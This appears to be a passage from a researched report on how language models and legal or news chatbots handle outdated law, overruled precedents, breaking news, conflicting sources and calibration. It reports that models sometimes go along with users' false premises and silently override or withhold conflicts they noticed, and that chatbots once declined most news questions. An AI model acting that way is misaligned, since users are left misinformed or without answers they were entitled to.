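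The ranking step can also add bias. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanpei Fang and others (2025), who attached invented publication dates to passages and had language models rank them. The models ranked passages higher when they had recent dates, although the text was unchanged. Favouring recent dates is useful for most web searches but harmful for a case from 2008.

### How often cited law changes

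The German questions show what happens when the version of the law matters, but the reviewers chose them for that reason, so they don't show how often it matters. To learn how often the problem arises in actual disputes, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the statute book of 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the court cited at least one provision that the legislature had since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% at the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% at a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

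A decision counts as changed if any of its citations has changed, however trivially, so today's text could mislead in at most 50.7% of decisions. The rate of change over a short period is much lower. An earlier Thai benchmark by the same group used the 2024 statutes, and two years later 2.3% of its citations were out of date.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none grades whether a model used the right version of the law. This slightly overstates the problem, because their list includes the German benchmark, which has the version as one of its four criteria, but the general point holds. Of the 53, 44 cite statutes in their answer keys at least some of the time, and only 9 fully record which version the key relies on. On the rest, a model can score well by citing the right section number even if it read an incorrect version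 of that section.

### What the wrong text costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then built a benchmark from 1,670 of the court cases. In one case, a woman with social insurance died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the lump sum from her pension. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 text of the law did not include siblings among the eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that uses the current text will conclude that the sister is entitled to the money.

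Thirteen open models answered each case twice, once with the relevant provisions as worded at the time of the decision and once with today's wording. Both times they were also given the date of the decision. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric, which gives credit for reasoning as well as the verdict and allows at most 4 points for an answer with the wrong verdict.

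| Cited law since the decision | Cases | Points lost with current text | Right verdict, current text (%) | Right verdict, text in force (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 53.9 | 58.4 |

In 331 of the amended cases, only the wording of the law had changed, and using the current text did not lower the score. For example, a rule on dividing property after a divorce had replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse". In the other 428, the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the rule. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to one of them, and this changed which buyers could keep property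 they had acquired in good faith.

The loss on repealed law has a different cause. Today's statute book doesn't contain repealed provisions, so the models lacked the relevant text rather than being misled by a new rule. *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this gap arises. The paper lists validity in time among its requirements for legal evidence, yet the statute collection behind its Chinese research system holds only the 296 currently active laws.

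### Are these effects large?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues call the effects modest. Averaged over all 1,670 cases, reading the current text lowers scores by about 0.3 points out of 10, whereas giving a model the relevant provisions at all raises them by 0.8 to 2.4. Verdicts also change little. Even for repealed law, the text in force raised the share of correct verdicts by only 4.5 percentage points.

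But the 13 models averaged only about 3.5 points out of 10 with the correct text, so 0.3 is nearly a tenth of their score. Averages also hide the cases that matter, since an amendment that has no effect on most disputes can completely decide one of them, as it would the sister's claim.

The effect looks much larger in the German study for two reasons. Its reviewers kept only questions whose answer depends on the version of the law, while a Thai court may cite an amended provision that has little to do with the result. The German study also compares a model given no text with one given the right text, whereas the Thai study gives the model the right provision in both conditions and changes only the wording. The German study therefore indicates the risk once a lawyer knows that an amendment is decisive, and the Thai study indicates the average loss across varied disputes. Even the Thai set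 contains a higher proportion of changed law than the courts' decisions do, because its makers balanced it by decade and by amount of change.

The better models lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. A weak model that can't apply either text already has a low score, while a stronger one bases its answer on the text it reads. Akarajaradwong and colleagues infer that the penalty will grow as models improve, but that may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which they never tested with the current text. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 on a subset of the cases from memory alone, so it knows a good deal of Thai law and might notice that a provision is too recent for the case.

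Searching by date recovered only part of the loss. When the 13 models had to find the law themselves, they scored 0.11 points higher on amended law and 0.47 points higher on repealed law with an index filtered to the date of the decision than with an index of current law. The limiting factor was the search, which found the provisions the court had used 48% of the time with the dated index and 40% with the current one. Several models never searched.

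Filtering by the date of the decision doesn't always select the right version either. In some cases in the repealed group, the provision had already been repealed when the court ruled, presumably because the dispute had begun earlier. For those cases, a filter set to the day of the judgment removes the text that the judges applied.

### Precedents that a later court has overruled

In common-law countries such as the United States, much of the law consists of precedents, earlier judicial decisions that later courts must follow. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. When a legislature amends a statute, the new text replaces the old, but an overruled opinion stays in the database unchanged, and only other documents show that it has been overruled. A new precedent also usually governs earlier events, so the latest decision is more often the right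 one to apply than the latest version of a statute.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models can recognise an overruling when given the document that contains it. The study used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases and gave each model the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words. In the first task, the model had to name the case or cases that the later case overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the later case overruled a particular earlier one, and in the third, whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible.

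| Correct (%) | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5 did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the second task, but its errors were worse. It answered "false" in 55 cases, which would leave a lawyer believing that an overruled precedent still stands. Gemini answered "false" in only 5 cases and "unknown" in 131, which would at least give the lawyer a reason to check.

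GPT-5 was also much weaker on old cases. It named the overruled precedent in 82.5% of the cases decided since 1954, but in only 6 of the 17 decided before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 74.7% to 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to old-fashioned legal language and to training data dominated by modern texts. The study is mainly a reading test, since the opinion contains all the information required and the model never has to choose between an old rule and a new one, though Prior and colleagues describe it as a probe of recency bias. The strict marking lowers the scores, because a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit. All five models are more than a year old.

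The task was also easier than legal research in another way, because the model already had the later case. A lawyer normally starts with the older case and needs to find out whether any court has since overruled it. Research services provide a citator for this, an index that flags cases that have lost their authority. Without one, a search can return opinions that are no longer good law. That was part of the reason Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, decided against building a search over all state and federal decisions for public defenders in New Jersey. Their tool instead searches the office's own past briefs and internal documents, including alerts about overturned cases.

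### Commercial research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research, have complete databases and citators, so their AI products ought to avoid this problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three of them in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. They graded every answer by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

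By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4, which was given no documents. Seventy of the questions concerned overturned cases, recent developments or differences between courts, and the error rates on these were only slightly higher than on the other questions.

In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered an abortion question with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which the citator marked as sound. But *Reynolds* describes the *Casey* standard, and the tool repeated that description as current law. Checking that each cited case was still valid would not have caught this error.

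Several errors in the main study involved law that was no longer in force. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented a California search rule as good law and cited in support the decision that overturned it. The tool also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the judgment that struck the ban down. In both cases the retrieved document contained the correct answer but also described the old rule, and the tool treated that description as the holding.

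Westlaw's citator may have made some errors harder to find. In many answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out cases the citator had red-flagged. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the flagged citation that would have warned them.

Outdated law wasn't the main cause of error. Magesh and colleagues identified "inapplicable authority" as a cause of 38% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, 23% in Westlaw and 34% in Ask Practical Law AI, which is about 6% to 8% of all the questions put to each product. The category also includes sources from the wrong court, statute or state, so overruled cases account for only part of it. In Westlaw, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations.

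These figures describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and nobody appears to have published a comparable retest of the three. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer legal products and ChatGPT with human lawyers on 200 US research questions. All four systems scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But *VLAIR* did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) still quoted the 2024 results.

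Test results about law can also become outdated when the law changes. One answer that Magesh and colleagues marked wrong said that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders. That was false in spring 2024 because the Fifth Circuit had struck down a federal ban in the *Rahimi* case. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June, so a model that correctly states the current law would be marked wrong under an answer key from April.

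### Stale law and invented citations

Public discussion of AI in law has mostly concerned invented citations, such as the fictional cases from ChatGPT that led a court to sanction a New York lawyer in 2023. Overruled cases are useless in court too, but they come from a different failure and need a different check. Looking up a citation exposes an invented case, but an overruled case is in the database under the name and number that the model gave.

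Vendors' promises have tended to cover only the first kind. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true of the *Casey* answer in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document. In that sense it could also be true of the answer Lexis+ AI gave when asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, because the tool offered a real opinion by another judge.

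The best models now rarely invent statutes. In the Thai benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 provisions from memory and all of them existed, while the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni made up 53% of its citations. Neither figure shows whether the model used the right version of the law. When the 13 open models read the current text in cases where the rule had changed, their scores fell by 0.45 points, but the accuracy of their citations fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They cited the right section but applied the wrong rule, so software that checks only section numbers would have missed nearly all of the decline.

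### Does a remembered statute override the one supplied?

The standard test of whether a model relies on its memory or the text it is given would be easy to run in law, for example by changing the deadline to appeal in the text of a statute. No study discussed here ran this test, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest test of this question is in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), where models chose which of several summaries matched a case described in a passage of a judgment. When the researchers replaced every case name and citation in the passages with made-up ones, the models gave the same answer 88% of the time. This suggests that they mostly relied on the passage and didn't just recognise a famous case. But the legal content stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test what models do when a passage conflicts with the law they learned in training.

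The Thai results show that models follow the supplied text to some degree, because a model that answered purely from memory would have scored the same whichever version it read. However, most of the 13 models could recall very little Thai law, so the text had little to override.

The German results are more consistent with the model relying on memorized law. With the date filter on, the context contained only provisions valid on the relevant date, yet about a quarter of ChatGPT-5.1's answers on new law got less than a perfect grade for using the right version. In some of these cases, the search may have missed the provision and the model fallen back on the old rule. In others, the model may have had the new text and still applied the old rule, but the grades don't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

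One answer from Ask Practical Law AI looks like the second kind. Asked when the undue burden standard applies in abortion cases, it answered as though *Casey* were still good law and cited three articles. All three discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one has "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The model had probably learned the *Casey* standard strongly from decades of legal writing, and Magesh and colleagues suggest more generally that a model may stick to a rule that was very common in its training data when a retrieved document gives a different one. But the articles presumably describe the old standard too, and the model may have been given only those passages. Nobody outside the company could see which ones it received.

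## What happens when the news contradicts what a model remembers?

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the technology magazine WIRED asked four AI assistants about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, also denied there had been an invasion. The cognitive scientist Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant didn't make this mistake.

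In a typical conflict experiment, a researcher gives the model a document that contradicts what it remembers, but ChatGPT apparently had only the question and its memory.

### Why ChatGPT answered from memory

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because this version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this explanation. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so its memory was probably still out of date.

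The cutoff explains why the memory was wrong, but not why ChatGPT relied on it. Searching costs money and makes users wait, so assistants don't search for every question. According to CJR, an automated routing system uses the prompt and its context to determine whether to search. Without a search, the model receives no news reports and answers from memory, even if it would readily have accepted a report that contradicted that memory. The companies don't disclose how their routing works.

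Deciding whether a question needs fresh information is especially hard for sudden events, because the model has to recognise that the answer may have changed. It can infer from an election calendar that a country may have a new president, but raids follow no schedule. The model's training text contained years of news with Maduro in office and nothing about his capture, so the question looked like a misunderstanding that the model could correct without searching. But that mismatch is also a reason to search. A user who asks about an event missing from the training text either believes something false or has newer information, and the model can't tell which without checking.

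CJR blames "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools". Two answers on two dates are weak evidence of inconsistency, and there are other explanations. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure, and it answered correctly, apparently because OpenAI had already patched the problem. By 5 January there were also many more reports to find. Under any of these explanations, the fault would be in the search and routing software around the model, which a company can change far more quickly than it can retrain the model. But Marcus expects companies to keep patching such failures one at a time, because the underlying model is always out of date.

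Perplexity's error may have had a different cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computation on the question and may have answered from old data. A user could not have known this.

Perplexity's wording made matters worse. It gave a date for its true claim that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but gave none when it denied the invasion. It also told the user that credible reporting didn't support the premise of the question. CJR worries that such answers will persuade people that someone has deceived them. It also objects to WIRED's advice to remember that assistants are likely to be out of date, because users can't see or control the routing. The companies advertise live search, so CJR calls the failure to use it on a plain question about current events a "product defect".

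### Six chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots get the news wrong, which the Maduro case can't show. The study tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, using the day's top 15 articles from each of six regional BBC News services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, or 2,100 in total, with plausible wrong options such as a number close to the right one. One question asked for the host city of the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. All six chatbots answered each day's questions in parallel, with web search available, for a total of 12,600 answers.

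Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The order of the top two is weak evidence of which is better, since they were less than a point apart and Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions. These scores are high for events that the BBC had usually reported within the past 24 hours. On an earlier benchmark based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

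Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a model can eliminate options or recognise the right one. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the models a day's questions both with and without the options. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Grok 4 lost 13 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. People usually ask chatbots about the news without supplying possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy they would get.

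Suzgun and colleagues also turned off web search for the US and Canada questions. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 went from fewer than one error a day to about 12 a day, out of 25 questions, so its high score depended on search.

Even so, 51% to 61% seems high for events after the models' training ended, since guessing among five options would give 20%. If a model knows or can infer the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + 0.2(1 − k). For the average score of about 57%, k is about 0.46. Many news stories concern people and disputes that a model has already read about, so it can often infer which option is most likely. This makes an out-of-date model harder to spot, because it will get roughly half of the day's news right.

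Most of these questions couldn't have revealed an error like ChatGPT's denial of the raid. Each one gave the date, a strong hint that the model needed recent information. Each was also worded as if the event had happened, and none of the five answer options was "that didn't happen". The scores therefore measure how well chatbots find details when a question is clearly about recent news, not how often they fail to recognise that they need recent news.

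### What caused the errors

The six models made 1,497 errors. Three language models sorted them into eight categories by majority vote.

| Cause of error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8 |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7 |
| Model had the right information but gave it in an unusable format | 9.2 |
| Model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2 |
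| Model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5 |
| Model misread the right source | 3.3 |
| Model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8 |
| Model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

The first two causes, both failures of retrieval, account for 71.5% of the errors. Models rarely misread the right source once they had it.

Models overrode retrieved evidence in only 123 answers, about 1% of the total. Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with less than 10% for each of the other models. But Gemini 3 Pro made so few errors that this comes to about 28 answers out of 2,100. Some answers that replaced an article's figure with a standard one were arguably correct. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the standard figure is 4,096 km. The two figures matched different answer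 options, and the one matching the article was scored as correct.

Memory may have caused more than the 8.2% of errors attributed to it. When a search finds nothing useful, the model has to abstain, guess or rely on what it remembers, and the table lists any resulting error as a retrieval failure. If memory caused all of those errors, its share would be 47%, so the true figure is between 8% and 47%. The categories are also approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

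When a model takes a wrong answer from a related source, it has usually missed a conflict between documents. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's article gave 7%, while English-language shipping reports give 10% to 12%, probably because they use a different period or definition. The model found the higher figure and reported it accurately. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they match the evidence the model found but don't answer the question. If the search had returned both figures, the model could at least have reported the difference.

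Access to sources also affects what a search can find. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site. During the two weeks, Claude never cited the BBC, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect how far each company complies with the BBC's rules as much as the quality of its search. A chatbot whose developer respects the restrictions has to find the same fact in another outlet, which may report slightly different details.

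Results from political fact-checking also suggest that retrieval is the main weakness. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Web search wasn't enough to make the models accurate. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles instead raised the best system's macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.90. Those summaries, which don't exist in the first hours after an event, presumably often contained the verdict, so the test mainly shows that models can use the right evidence once they have it.

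### Why the Hindi answers were worse

All six models did worst in Hindi, where their average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. Accuracy in Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish was within about two points of English, so only Hindi showed a large drop.

The models also seemed to understand Hindi. They wrote it fluently, and without search they answered nearly 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, about the same share as in English. But search helped less in Hindi, adding as little as 15 points for GPT-5, compared with 31 points on the US and Canada questions.

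Suzgun and colleagues think the searches often returned English pages instead of the relevant Hindi article, as with the merchant sailors. When answering Hindi questions, models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. But it accounted for only 3.1% of citations, against 2.2% for the Hindi news site Aaj Tak, so this hints at the cause but is far from proving it. Better evidence is that models from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions, which suggests their search systems share a weakness.

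Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which models do worse on in every language. One question was about the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, details that few English outlets would report. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic. They also ran all the searches from servers in the United States, and a search engine might return more Hindi pages to someone in India.

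### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the US and Canada service over four days and gave four models 100 altered questions each. They also added a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

One altered question asked who made up the group of six that survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One option was six friends and three mountain guides, which was how the BBC described the nine people who died. A model that matched the wording without checking whom it described would choose that option, even though it lists nine people rather than six.

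| | Correct, ordinary questions, all regions (%) | Correct, false premise (%) | Flagged the false premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | about 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |

GPT-5 did little better than chance, which is 17% with six options, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models take the user's account of an event as given and then look for information that fits it. If so, searching can make the false premise seem better supported.

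Grok 4 chose the correct option more often than it flagged the false premise, so in at least 11 of its 100 answers it was right without mentioning the premise was false. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its search, which often found the correct facts anyway. But they also equate accuracy on this test with the rate of abstention, and a model that found nothing about the survivors would have abstained too. In at least 32 answers, Claude noticed the false premise while reasoning but still chose a wrong option. That might matter less in a conversation if the model told the user about its doubts.

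The mistakes also differ in how much harm they could do. Another question was what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC's figure was 53%, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that answered 53% was marked wrong, although a user would have got the right number with the wrong source. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive and don't treat them as everyday error rates, because they wrote the false premises deliberately and tested only English.

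ChatGPT rejected a true premise in January, while GPT-5 accepted most of the false ones in February. These results are compatible, because the capture of a president contradicts much of what a model has learned, whereas a small error in the avalanche story contradicts none of it. The model learned nothing about the avalanche in training, and a search returns articles that match most of the question. Models may therefore be more likely to reject reports of dramatic events than altered details in real stories, although nobody has tested the two kinds of claim side by side.

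### Broader counts of errors in news answers

The most widely quoted figure on chatbots and news is an older, broader measure from an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot news questions in 14 languages. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of responses, factual accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. These figures add up to more than 45% because some responses had more than one problem.

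The 45% includes responses whose facts were right but whose sourcing was poor, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The 20% is closer to a measure of factual error, but it doesn't isolate knowledge conflicts. It would include outdated answers from memory, misread articles and faithful copies of another outlet's mistakes. It also can't be compared directly with the 12% of multiple-choice answers that Suzgun's group marked wrong, because a journalist who reads a whole response can find an error anywhere in it.

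Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a later study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. This figure is higher than the EBU study's, but the two studies used different questions, chatbots and standards, so the difference doesn't mean that chatbots had become less accurate.

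Figures like these go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. The EBU's figures were already more than a year old by December 2026.

### Answers that change from day to day

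Most of these studies asked each question once, so they can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer on another day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for accuracy, timeliness, consistency and two other qualities. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five listed in TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which seems to cover the same test.

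Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many chatbot answers were accurate and reliable. But chatbots sometimes missed a change in a policy or figure and gave the old answer as current, which could mislead people about their rights or benefits. Several also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers.

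A chatbot's answer may change overnight because the system searches one day and not the next, the search returns different pages, or the company updates the software. Models also choose their words partly at random. A user who gets a correct answer once therefore can't be sure of getting it again. If a chatbot had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of other days, its chance of being right 70 days in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Even at 99% a day, the chance would be only about half. A chatbot can therefore give a few inconsistent answers over ten weeks and still have high average accuracy, but its wrong answers can still mislead the people who receive them.

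In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact tested how chatbots respond to claims that its reporters were checking. A reporter asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing the fact check, and asked it again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and 6 after. Several of these entries cover more than one model. Full Fact doesn't report how many answers were correct, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

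Most of the errors concerned images and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. After Full Fact published its article, all three corrected the mistake. Their memory hadn't changed, but a search could now find a reliable page. Two Gemini models, however, continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok had made the same mistake but used the fact check to correct it.

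New mistakes also appeared. Asked whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but attributed a false quotation to Mamdani. After the fact check was published, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. He had taken office only that January, so Grok may have been relying on older knowledge.

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it tried the same claims on its website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. Google's result is weaker evidence than it sounds because Google ran its test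 after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could probably find published fact checks of many of the claims.

### Hoaxes and true events

A model can't tell a hoax from surprising but real news without searching, because nothing in its memory supports either. A model that tends to reject unfamiliar claims will protect its users from many hoaxes, but it will also deny events that have just happened.

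There is good evidence of the protection. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and put them to popular chatbots and search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

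The chatbots probably do better partly because they can compare pages with each other and with what they remember, and then reject a propaganda site's claim. Memory helps because many propaganda stories repeat old themes that fact-checkers have already addressed. A search engine, by contrast, ranks pages by how well they match the query, so a propaganda site that uses the same words as the question can rank highly.

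However, the stories NPR and NewsGuard chose were all false. A chatbot that denied every surprising claim would get a perfect score on such a test, but it would also have denied Maduro's capture. The result shows that chatbots resist propaganda well, but not whether they are too sceptical of real news.

Chatbots can also avoid repeating falsehoods by declining to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots in 2024 declined most questions about news and politics. A year later, NewsGuard found false information in 35% of answers on news topics, up from 18%. Some of the increase probably came from chatbots answering more questions, because a refusal can't contain a false claim. The share of Gemini's answers with false information rose from 7% to 17% over the year, while Claude's didn't change. The earlier caution had some value, but it also left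 people without answers about real events.

A model that denies every startling claim can look accurate and still misinform many people. Suppose 100 such claims circulate in a month and 95 are false. The model is right about 95% of the claims, but far more people will ask about the capture of a president than about an obscure hoax. If the five true claims attract half of all the questions, half of the model's answers will be false denials, and most of those will come on the days when people most need the news.

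Full Fact also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Suspicion of the post was justified, because people were sharing the video with a false caption, but the model applied it to the footage itself. Gemini gave the same wrong answer after the fact check appeared.

A search can separate many true events from hoaxes. For example, reputable outlets had already reported the raid on Caracas when WIRED asked about it. Searching works less well in the first minutes after an event, when there may be no reliable reports. A model can then honestly say that it can't find confirmation yet, but not that the event didn't happen. Even when a search finds a correct report, models sometimes still answer from their training data if the fact is one that changes, such as who holds an office.

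Searching also exposes a model to hoaxes. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

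## Can users tell that the sources disagreed?

Suppose a chatbot finds two web pages with opposite answers on whether exercise lowers cholesterol. If it replies only "yes", the user can't tell that the pages disagreed. The answer may be right, but the user has no reason to look further.

Users often don't have time to check every answer, so it helps them to see which ones rest on conflicting sources. For example, a model might give 100 answers, 20 of which rest on conflicting sources. If 8 of those 20 are wrong, along with 2 of the other 80, a user who checks 20 answers at random will find about 2 of the 10 errors. A user who checks the 20 answers with conflicting sources can find 8.

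Models often recognise conflicts that they don't mention, so a model's silence doesn't prove that it missed one. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models instructed to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task, they gave no hint of it in 50% of responses and stated that the personas were incompatible in only 7%. These conflicts were between instructions, so the percentages may not carry over to conflicts between documents.

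### Confidence

A user might take a confident answer as a sign that the sources agree. This is only safe if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

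ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and n is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives six answers with 95% confidence, and three are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 45 percentage points. It gives the other four with 65% confidence, and three are right, so the gap is 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

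A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users pick out the wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of 0. Researchers therefore also calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

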